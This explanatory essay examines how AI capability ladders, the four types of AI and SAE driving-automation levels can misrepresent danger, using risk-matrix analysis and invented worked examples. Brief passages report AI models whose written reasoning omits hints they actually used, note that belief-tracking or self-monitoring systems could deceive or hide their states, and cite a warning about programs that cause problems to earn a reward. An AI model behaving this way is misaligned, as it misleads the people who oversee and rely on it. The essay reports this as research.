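# How AI levels, types and risk tiers can mislead about danger

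## What a capability ladder measures, and what risk depends on

Companies, standards bodies, teachers and lawmakers often sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems into ordered classes, such as types, stages, levels or tiers. Any such scheme is a *capability ladder*, and each class in it is a *rung*. Ladders are popular because few people can inspect an AI system for themselves, and a single number or word is easy to remember and to write into a contract or a law. Many ladders don't measure danger, but readers often take a high rung to mean a threat and a low one to mean safety. Whether they are right depends on what the ladder measures.

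Eight ladders, or families of ladders, come up often. Introductory courses and company websites divide AI into four types, from reactive machines to self-aware ones. Engineers grade driving automation on six levels, by how much of the driving the car takes over. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have each published levels of general intelligence. Researchers have proposed autonomy levels for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools with little supervision. The EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, has risk tiers. Governments have also set legal thresholds based on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI also rates the dangerous abilities of its models, with "Critical" at the top, and Anthropic ties its precautions to safety levels.

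### What risk depends on

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, the usual definition in safety engineering. Engineers distinguish risk from a hazard, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, defines as a potential source of harm. A tank of petrol is a hazard, and how much risk it poses depends on where it is and whether anyone smokes nearby.

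With AI, the hazard is usually a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could cause severe harm if someone used or misdirected it, such as breaking into well-defended computers. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as the root of the danger because so many abilities can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins.

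*Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it is free to act, as distinct from what it is able to do. Systems with similar abilities can have different propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes a study of language models that researchers trained a little further to sound warm. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a ladder built on test scores would have put both on the same rung. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws the same distinction for loss of control. To assess that risk, assessors need to know whether a system is able to undermine human control, and also how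 often and why it does so.

*Exposure* is how many people or systems an AI can affect, and through which tools and permissions. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the chance that a dangerous capability leads to harm. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, covers both. The sources of risk it lists include access to tools and physical systems, the number of users, the level of human oversight, and how easily an adversary can remove a model's guardrails. Recital 110 of the AI Act describes the gravest risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach.

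How a developer releases a model can change both exposure and safeguards without changing capability. The developer may offer the model as a monitored online service, or may publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model without monitoring.

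Risk depends partly on factors outside the AI system. Koessler and colleagues mention the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. If a hospital fixes security flaws in its software, every model that can hack becomes slightly less dangerous, but their level on a capability ladder stays the same.

A ladder, by contrast, usually orders systems by one variable, which inside AI companies is most often capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the most common tool in the companies' safety frameworks is the *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which a company or law requires stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute, which stands in for capability, a very imperfect one. They also criticize the companies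 for asking mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and seldom how likely that harm is, which can make the thresholds too strict. Other ladders use variables outside the four components, such as whether a driver must watch the road or whether a machine has a memory.

Even people who know that risk depends on more than capability tend to fall back on capability alone. Under the Code of Practice, companies must consider a model's propensities and the degree of human oversight, as well as its capabilities, when they identify risks. Yet the tiers they use to judge those risks must be based on capabilities, as CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

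### When a higher rung means more danger

A rung is a usable guide to danger only if one condition holds. If system A stands on a higher rung than system B, A should be at least as dangerous as B:

rung(A) > rung(B) ⇒ danger(A) ≥ danger(B)

This is the *tracking condition*. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes a nearly identical requirement called monotonicity. The condition is weak because it doesn't limit how much systems on the same rung can differ. A ladder that put every system in the world on one rung would meet it but would be useless.

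A ladder can break the condition by *under-classification*, placing a system on a lower rung than its danger warrants, or by *over-classification*, placing it on a higher one. Suppose a ladder grades four invented systems from 1 to 4 by general ability, and an analyst somehow knows the probability and size of the harm each might do. Multiplying the two gives each system's expected harm.

| Invented system | Rung | Chance of a serious accident in a year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm per year | Rung by expected harm |
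|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent on a sealed laboratory network | 4 | 0.1% | $50 million | $50,000 | 3 |
| Help-desk agent that can only answer questions | 3 | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| Coding assistant with control of a hospital chain's servers | 2 | 2% | $200 million | $4 million | 4 |
| Photo sorter on a home computer | 1 | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | 1 |

The coding assistant is two rungs below the research agent but has 80 times its expected harm. It is under-classified, and the two agents above it are over-classified. The ladder still orders four of the six pairs among the four systems correctly by expected harm, but both pairs it gets wrong include the coding assistant, which accounts for more than 98% of the total expected harm.

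Expected harm is only one way to reduce danger to a number. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators who deal with deaths more often set several limits, each pairing a severity with a likelihood. A ladder can also use risk itself instead of a proxy. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year counts as "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". These two levels and the band between them make three rungs. Because the rungs are defined by the risk of death, they track that danger as long as the estimates are sound.

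Numbered levels can also mislead by tempting people to do arithmetic with them. Krisper explains the problem using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. Weight is a ratio scale, on which four kilograms is twice two kilograms. An *ordinal scale* gives only order, like the finishing places in a race, where second place may have come a second or an hour ahead of third. Capability ladders are ordinal, so level 4 is above level 2 but is not twice level 2, and the step from 3 to 4 may be far larger or far smaller than the step from 1 to 2. Renumbering the levels in the table 1, 5, 6 and 90 would not change the ladder's content. An average of levels therefore means nothing, yet engineers routinely do this kind of arithmetic. One standard method multiplies ranks from 1 to 10 to get a "risk priority number". Krisper remarks that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk"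 by the words "moderate impact". Multiplying 3 by 2 looks respectable even when the numbers only stand for those words.

### Cox on risk matrices

The best-known analysis of the problems with sorting risks into coarse classes is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a table with categories of frequency along one side and categories of severity along the other, and each cell carries a rating such as low, medium or high. Militaries, health services and construction firms use them. Cox examined their mathematics and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

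Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but an ounce counts as negligible harm, so the first machine rates medium and the second rates high. Over a week, though, the first machine loses 52.5 pounds of fuel and the second loses ten.

Redrawing the cells cannot remove the fault entirely. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. If risk is probability times severity, points of equal risk lie along a downward-sloping curve. The cell borders are vertical or horizontal and cannot follow that curve, so some points in a higher-rated cell carry less risk than some points in a lower-rated one. Cox proposed applying the tracking condition only to the two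 extremes, so that every risk in the top category exceeds every risk in the bottom category. Even this requires that no top-rated cell share an edge with a bottom-rated one, so the matrix needs at least three ratings.

Risk matrices perform worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the severe harms are the rare ones. Cox showed this with a two-by-two matrix, which *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains step by step. The matrix rates a hazard low if it is low on both scales, high if it is high on both, and medium if it is low on one and high on the other. In the example, both scales run from 0 to 1, the border between low and high is 0.5, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.75.

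- The first has frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10. It is high on one scale, so it rates medium. Its risk is 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065.
- The second has frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35. It is low on both scales, so it rates low. Its risk is 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, more than twice as large.

On these assumptions, every hazard in the low cell has a risk between 0.125 and about 0.141, and every hazard in a medium cell has a risk below 0.125. Anyone who uses the matrix to compare a medium hazard with a low one will therefore get the order wrong for every pair, including this one, while tossing a coin would give the right order half the time.

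It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested it on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking), which is the condition for Cox's argument, and risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand. But the real infections rated medium carried more risk than those rated low. The researchers found a reversal only after adding data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case.

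A capability ladder is cruder than a matrix, since it normally has one axis instead of two. Cox's argument also applies to ladders if the other components of risk tend to fall as capability rises, and there are reasons to expect that they sometimes do. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, so the most capable models can have the fewest users. It also reports that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Strict duties on the upper rungs make the systems there less dangerous without changing the systems below, so a ladder may become a misleading ranking of danger because its duties work.

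### The case for ladders

Krisper advises dropping risk matrices and estimating risks in real quantities, with probability distributions. This is plainly right for a fuel leak, but hardly anyone can supply the figures needed to do it for AI. Koessler and colleagues, who would like companies to set explicit limits on risk, concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that strict limits would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Capability is easier to assess than risk, and training compute is easier still, because a developer can measure and even forecast it early in development. They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. Explicit judgments about acceptable risk would guide where those thresholds are set.

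Ladders also make duties predictable. A company that knows in advance what each rung requires can plan for it, and outsiders can check whether it complied. According to CSET, the main benefit of the European tiers is that a company must set them beforehand, so it cannot quietly relax its tolerance for risk when a release date is near. This seems to be the strongest argument for ladders, and it holds even if the rungs track danger only roughly.

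Ladders give everyone a common vocabulary, but people can use the same word and understand it differently. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total and found that matrices are not always better than plain text at presenting risks. Still, specialists who know the flaws tend to prefer fixing matrices to abandoning them. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, acknowledge that matrices can lead to perverse weather warnings and propose a more coherent way to build warnings from them. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, as long as people use the result to inform a decision and don't treat it as the decision itself.

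Four questions help to judge whether a particular ladder deserves that kind of trust:

- **What orders the rungs?** The variable may be a component of risk, a proxy for one, or something unrelated to harm.
- **Who assigns them?** Often it is the company that makes or sells the system, an arrangement known as *self-classification*.
- **What follows from a rung?** It may be nothing at all, or it may be a great deal of money. Under one car-safety standard, Krisper notes, a borderline judgment that moves a product down a single grade can halve the cost of developing it, which gives whoever makes the judgment a reason to lean.
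- **Does the rung change when the danger does?** A system can gain new tools, a million new users or a way around its safeguards long after someone has classified it.

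## The four types of AI: reactive, limited memory, theory of mind, self-aware

The four types come from a single article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Arend Hintze, then an assistant professor of integrative biology and computer science at Michigan State University, published it in November 2016. The World Economic Forum republished it the same month as *The four types of AI* (2016).

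Hintze was answering a White House report from the month before. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a digest by a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes the report at length. Its authors expected general AI to be at least decades away and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Hintze complained that they had concentrated on the duller kind of AI and neglected his own field, which uses simulated evolution to develop intelligent systems. His types marked the barriers that researchers would have to cross before machines could resemble people:

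- **Reactive machines** have no memory and respond only to what is in front of them. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined the pieces on the board and chose among the possible moves without learning from past mistakes.
- **Limited memory** machines can look a little way into the past. A self-driving car tracks the speed and direction of the cars around it, but does not keep what it sees as experience to learn from.
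- **Theory of mind** machines would understand that others have thoughts and emotions that affect how they behave. The term comes from psychology.
- **Self-aware** machines would also form a picture of themselves. Coursera, which sells online courses, illustrates the step as the difference between "I'm hungry" and "I know I am hungry".

This classification ranks the first two types by memory and the last two by human mental traits. Neither criterion measures how much harm a system could do.

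### How the types spread

The types have since become standard teaching material, often without Hintze's name. *The different types of AI explained*, from the trade publisher TechTarget, credits them to unnamed "experts". Marr (2021), in *What are the Four Types of AI?*, told business readers that most people outside technology don't know about them. GCFGlobal's free online course, *The AI Revolution*, gives them a lesson. Coursera, whose editors last consulted Hintze's article in May 2026, does credit him and tells students, "Only reactive machine AI and limited memory AI currently exist". *Theme Briefing*, in the October 2024 issue of the mining trade magazine MINE, suggested that the other two "might be decades away".

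Schools use the types too, but they don't agree on which ones exist. *A quick guide to Artificial Intelligence* (Southgate, Blackmore and colleagues, 2024), a poster for older students in Australia, places theory-of-mind AI "only in science fiction". Wayne RESA's *Guidelines and Considerations for AI in Education* (2023), written for school leaders in Michigan, labels it "Present Day".

At least one legislature has also used the scheme. The Parliament of South Africa's research report *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Parliaments* (2026) lists the four types among others and concludes that such classifications "help guide responsible AI integration". Its chapter on risks doesn't rely on them, and covers deepfakes, disinformation, surveillance and bias, all of which people can produce with the less advanced types of AI.

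Nobody has the authority to assign a type, and writers classify the same products differently. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* calls Netflix's recommendation engine reactive. The Parliament of South Africa cites IBM but puts recommendation engines under limited memory. IBM puts Amazon's Alexa under limited memory, while the Hawaiʻi State Department of Education calls Alexa reactive, though it teaches a variant whose types are reactive, predictive and generative AI. Coursera lists self-driving cars under both reactive and limited memory.

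The definitions of reactive and limited-memory AI overlap. In Lenovo's *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reactive system can be a trained model that stays fixed during use and has no information about the user beyond the input. A limited-memory system draws on training data or recent context. A language-model chatbot usually fits both definitions, because its parameters stay fixed during use and the software includes the earlier conversation in each new input.

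### A rung that holds almost everything

Most writers classify chatbots as limited memory, as IBM does with ChatGPT. This puts a 2016 car that keeps itself in its lane in the same category as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, its highest level of danger, for its hacking ability. In 2026, Coursera said that AI had reached limited memory, which a reader could already have learned in 2016.

Many systems can share a type without violating the tracking condition, but Marr's version of the types probably does violate it. He writes that Kismet, a robot introduced in 2000 that recognized emotions and copied them with its eyebrows, lips and ears, showed some aspects of theory-of-mind AI. By his account, a robot face was partway to a type that, according to Coursera, no system had reached in 2026.

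### Testing for theory of mind

Scientists disagree about whether today's models qualify as theory-of-mind AI. Psychologists test theory of mind in children with *false-belief tasks*. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally believes it is.

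*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how the psychologist Michal Kosinski tried this on language models. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that the models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But when Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks in 2023, GPT-3.5 often passed the original version and failed the altered one. In one altered task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but the bag is transparent, so the character should see that the label is wrong.

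The disagreement has continued. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) concludes, mostly from older models, that language models "have reached key developmental benchmarks". *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) cites one paper whose title credits models with adult human performance and another whose title calls the benchmarks "broken". Sclar and colleagues (2025) generated stories in which characters come and go, talk to each other and move things, and searched for the combinations of these actions that were hardest for models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that on those stories GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Both models date from 2024, and adults sometimes fail altered tasks too.

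Sahin and colleagues examined the models' internal workings instead of adding another score. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model that has 1,920 *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They wrote pairs of nearly identical stories in which Alice either looks away while an object moves or keeps watching. They recorded a head's output on one story, used it to replace that head's output while the model processed the other, and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

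Heads in the middle layers tracked whether Alice's belief still matched the world, and a mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The researchers then repeated the procedure with two tasks that involve no minds, one about an outdated photograph and one about a variable in a computer program copied before the original changed. The model used largely the same middle-layer heads for these tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.90 with the pattern for code and 0.76 with that for photographs, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers also extracted a signal from the photograph task and added it to 22 of these heads during the belief task. It shifted the model's answers at least as much as the signal from the belief task itself (23.2 against 20.9, in the raw scores from which the model picks its next word).

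This model seems to have a general way of detecting that a record is out of date, and it treats a person's belief as one more record, though the researchers leave open whether it also does something specific to beliefs. In people, one brain region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The result may be enough for those who define theory of mind by what a system can do, but not for those who require dedicated machinery.

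### Testing for self-awareness

Nobody has a test for self-awareness in the full sense, so researchers study *introspection*, the ability to report one's own internal states accurately. Conversation cannot show whether a model has this ability, because a model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has one. To get around this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected the pattern of activity that represents a known concept into a model's processing and asked the model what it noticed. In some scenarios the models detected the injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally did best. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an open model with 32 billion parameters could also detect injected concepts, and that the right prompt greatly improved detection.

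Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such tests measure introspection. They re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, but simple classifiers given only the input text did just as well. In the second, models had to detect tampering with their internal states. They could not reliably distinguish tampering from an odd input, which suggests they were detecting that something was unusual without identifying its source.

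In a later experiment, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered models' hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, so the models could not have found the answer in the text. The paper concludes that models process information about their internal states before they report it, and calls this a functional form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. This addresses Singh and colleagues' first objection better than their second, since a model can still react to a disturbance without recognizing it as internal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. For example, when researchers planted hints in questions, models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases. In classic experiments, people similarly gave confident reasons for their choices that were not the real causes.

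### Harm without a mind

If the sceptics are right about both traits, every model stays at limited memory. Otherwise, some models move up one or two types, but their abilities, such as breaking into a network, are the same either way.

The traits do matter for some dangers. A system that keeps track of what people believe can deceive them more easily, and one that can monitor its own states might be better at hiding them. But severe harm can occur without either trait. MIRI records that AAAI, the American AI society, told the White House in 2016 that the main problems in controlling autonomous systems were speed and scale. Such systems can make decisions faster and more widely than people can monitor. AAAI gave the example of high-speed trading in financial markets, where nobody thinks the software has feelings. In the same consultation, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute warned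 about programs that cause problems to earn a reward for solving them, which a program may do simply because its reward was badly chosen.

The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. In his guide, Marr similarly raises the possibility of machines taking over the world only when he discusses the self-aware type.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

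A related scale sorts AI by breadth. *Narrow* AI handles particular tasks, *general* AI could do any intellectual task that a human can, and *superintelligent* AI would surpass humans. IBM combines the two scales by putting reactive and limited-memory systems under narrow AI, theory of mind under general AI, and self-awareness under super AI. This implies that general ability must come with an understanding of feelings, though a system could do most office work without one. The *Artificial Intelligence Curriculum Teacher Handbook for Class XI*, which India's central school board (CBSE) produced with IBM's support, adds "broad" AI between narrow and general and describes self-aware machines as "far from current capabilities".

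IBM states that narrow AI "is the only type of AI that exists today". It counts ChatGPT as narrow because ChatGPT is limited to the single task of text-based chat. But chat can be used for many different tasks, just as a lawyer can do many kinds of work by email.

People can easily take "narrow" to mean "safe". In the 2016 consultation, a respondent from Boeing wrote that "the benefits of narrow AI are self-evident and should not be impeded", and associated "ominous consequences" only with general AI. The White House report was more careful, putting off superintelligence as a policy concern but calling for the government to address the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems. Narrowness limits how many things a system can do, but one capability may be enough to cause severe harm. For example, a program that only found and exploited flaws in hospital software would be narrow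 by any definition. Google DeepMind's levels of general intelligence allow for this by grading narrow systems separately, up to superhuman ones.

### The defence of the four types

The best defence of Hintze's scheme is that he never offered it as a scale of risk. It gives beginners four types that are easy to remember and a reason not to assume that a fluent chatbot must be conscious. Lenovo calls the types "educational constructs" and advises against treating them as a maturity model. The distinction between reactive and limited-memory systems can even help with safety, since a system that always gives the same response to the same input is easier to test. But Lenovo also describes the types as stages in the evolution of AI and lists "Governance clarity" among their strengths, both of which claim too much for a teaching device.

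No published study appears to have measured whether learning the four types changes how dangerous people think AI is, so it is unknown how much the scheme has misled anyone. Many courses and guides repeat the types, which shows that many people have encountered them but not what those people concluded. The types may also reflect an existing belief more than they create one, since the Chamber of Commerce had linked rogue AI to sentience before Hintze's article appeared.

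## The six levels of driving automation

Unlike the four types of AI, the levels of driving automation have an official definition. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued them in January 2014 in a standard known in the car industry as J3016. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). According to iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent version and now lists it for revision.

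These levels also have legal consequences. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, notes that the US car-safety regulator has adopted them and that carmakers use them in advertising. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) calls J3016 the leading standard in its field and points out that the state's vehicle code includes it. In California, whether a company needs a permit to test a feature on public roads can depend on the feature's level.

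### Who does what at each level

J3016 starts from the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include choosing a destination. A feature's level depends on how much of this task it performs and on who handles the *fallback*, which means taking over or bringing the car to a safe stop when something fails. It also depends on the feature's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the maker designed it to work, such as mapped motorways or one city centre.

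| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Feature does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Feature | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Feature | Feature | Person in the car, on request | Limited |
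| 4 | High driving automation | Feature | Feature | Feature | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Feature | Feature | Feature | No limits by design |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature can steer and brake for an hour without help and may detect some hazards, but the person behind the wheel is still driving and must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, that person may look away but must be ready to take over. J3016 gives the example of a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams and reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. The feature alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do so.

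A Level 4 feature cannot depend on a person stepping in. If a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, it has to turn on its hazard lights, pull over and park by itself. A feature that can do this only when there is a clear hard shoulder is Level 3.

Small differences in how people help a car can also change its level. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee behind the standard, gives an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A driverless car gets stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and contacts its operations centre. Other road users would see the same manoeuvre either way, but the car is at Level 3 if someone at the centre steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, and at Level 4 if that person only sends instructions that the car carries out.

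### What the levels leave out

The levels describe driving features, and one car may have features at different levels. Someone might drive to the motorway at Level 0, switch on a Level 3 feature there and use a Level 4 feature to park. Calling the car "Level 3" would be right only for the motorway part of the trip.

The levels also depend on the roles the manufacturer designed for the person and the feature, regardless of what either actually does. According to J3016, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. Similarly, a Level 2 feature is still Level 2 when the driver falls asleep, even though nobody is supervising it.

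A level also doesn't indicate how well the feature drives, so a car that drives badly can have the same level as one that drives well. The levels show only how the person and the machine divide responsibility, as The Autopian's *There Is No Such Thing As ‘Level 2++’ Autonomy* explains. AAA Northeast's *Automated Driving Terminology Causes Driver Confusion* describes tests of four cars with partial automation by AAA, the American motoring organisation. In moderate traffic, on curves and at busy junctions, testers saw cars leave their lanes, bounce from side to side within them and brake too little.

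J3016 doesn't count some of the most useful safety equipment as driving automation. It excludes automatic emergency braking, for example, because the system intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job. A car that can brake by itself to avoid hitting a pedestrian may therefore still be at Level 0.

The maker normally assigns the level, which requires a judgment about what the maker intends. SAE describes use of the standard as entirely voluntary. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, distinguishes two levels that a system can have during development. The *aspirational* level is what the developer hopes the system will eventually achieve, and the *functional* level is what the developer assumes it can achieve now. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver might have an aspirational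 level of 4 and a functional level of 2.

### Whether danger rises with the level

Consumer Reports says that a higher level does not make a car safer, and that some of the better systems worry its testers most, because people want to pick up their phones when a system performs well nearly all the time. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for more than 25 years, writes on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that researchers have known for decades that drivers lose attention when they no longer have to steer. He adds that people have died in cars with Level 2 features, some of them when the car ran under a lorry crossing its path.

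Simple arithmetic shows why a better feature can be more dangerous. Suppose a feature makes *e* errors per mile that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and the driver catches a share *c* of them. The number of crashes per mile is then:

crashes per mile = *e* × (1 − *c*)

The figures below are invented.

| Invented system | Level | Miles between dangerous errors | Share the driver catches | Miles between crashes |
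|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early motorway feature | 2 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| Improved motorway feature | 2 | 10,000 | 98% | 500,000 |
| Improved feature with no driver | 4 | 10,000 | None | 10,000 |
| Mature robotaxi | 4 | 5,000,000 | None | 5,000,000 |

The improved motorway feature is at the same level as the early one and makes a tenth as many errors, but the car crashes twice as often because its driver has stopped paying close attention. The safest and the most dangerous of the four systems are both at Level 4. If these figures were real, the levels would fail the tracking condition, even if their order were reversed.

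Waymo reports that its Level 4 robotaxis have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This suggests that a high level of automation is compatible with low danger, though the analysis is the company's own. It does not show that Level 4 is safer than Level 2, because their crash rates measure different things. A robotaxi's rate reflects the system, with some remote help, while a Level 2 feature's rate reflects both the system and a driver who may or may not be paying attention. The Level 2 rate also depends on whether the feature is counted as driving when the driver takes over a second before impact.

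Robotaxis and Level 2 features also operate in different conditions. Robotaxis stay within areas their operators have chosen, while many Level 2 features work mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Drivers can also switch a Level 2 feature off when the road looks difficult, so its record makes it look safer than it is.

Total harm also depends on how many miles are driven at each level. Consumer Reports places almost every new car sold in the United States between Levels 0 and 2. Even if Level 2 cars were safer per mile than robotaxis, Level 2 could account for far more deaths because people drive so many more miles with it.

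### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Carmakers dislike the label "Level 2" for their most advanced systems. Mobileye, which makes driving technology, uses the term "Level 2+". The Autopian reports that Mercedes-Benz dropped its Level 3 system and is instead promoting an assistance system it has called "Level 2++". Neither term appears in J3016. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes an industry now concentrating on Level 2+ systems that mimic Level 3 performance.

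The plus signs suggest that the car is most of the way to Level 3, but a Level 2++ driver has the same duty to watch the road as any other Level 2 driver. The Autopian compares the label to calling a clever six-year-old a "Kid++" and leaving the child alone for a weekend. Wendling also rejects levels in between. In her view, a car that performs the whole driving task but sometimes makes mistakes, so that the driver has to keep paying attention, has not reached Level 3.

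Koopman would rather define "Level 2+" than ban it, since companies will use the term with or without SAE's approval. He sees a safety problem in features that let drivers stop steering, and proposes that the car restrict where such features work and use cameras to check that drivers are watching. On this view, a defined Level 2+ could carry extra requirements. That would make it more useful than the present label, which describes the car's abilities but not how the car keeps drivers attentive.

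Companies have a commercial reason to stay at Level 2, where the driver is responsible for supervising the car and, in The Autopian's words, is "on the hook if anything goes wrong". Moving the same system to Level 3 would mean promising that people could safely look away. Wendling warns that a company making this promise for a system that is really at Level 2 would face serious liability. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep a system's official level low while giving it a more impressive unofficial one.

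### What drivers understand

In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested whether people could work out their own responsibilities from the levels. They surveyed 292 people online in July 2018. For each of six kinds of automation, participants read a name and a definition and chose which of four tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, and responding in an emergency. Each correct choice earned a point. Of the participants, 111 saw SAE's terms and definitions, and 181 saw simpler ones written by the researchers.

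The average score was 2.77 out of 4, which the researchers call a low to moderate understanding. Tossing a coin for each task would score 2 on average. Participants were best at telling apart the extremes, no automation and full automation. The lowest scores, between 1.35 and 1.62, were for the researchers' own versions of Level 4, one step below full automation, which had names such as "Part-Time Self-Driving".

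These participants did worse than chance because many shared the same misunderstanding. The definition described a car that does all of the driving in limited conditions, such as on motorways, so the expected answer was presumably that the person does nothing. Many must have thought they still had a job to do. This mistake is fairly harmless, since it only makes people watch the road when they don't need to, but someone who wrongly thinks they have nothing to do at Level 2 could die.

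The researchers' simpler wording worked better than SAE's for two of the six kinds of automation, did worse for two and made no significant difference for the other two. The participants were an unusual group, recruited through the websites of university transport centres and about 62 years old on average. Ordinary drivers may well understand less than they did, because the participants had just read a definition and most people buying a car have not.

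Brand names are a separate source of confusion. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports on a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Interviewers gave each driver two of five system names, chosen at random, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was running. Drivers were more likely to call each activity safe when the system was named "Autopilot" than when it had any of the other four names, which differed less from one another.

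All five names belonged to Level 2 systems, so the levels cannot explain the difference. The survey was nationally representative and assigned the names at random, which makes it good evidence that names change what people think is safe. However, it did not measure how anyone drove, and people who own a car with Autopilot may learn its limits from experience.

An AAA survey found that 40% of Americans believed partially automated systems could drive a car by themselves. AAA blames names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist, but the percentage alone does not show whether the names misled people or people overestimate the technology in general.

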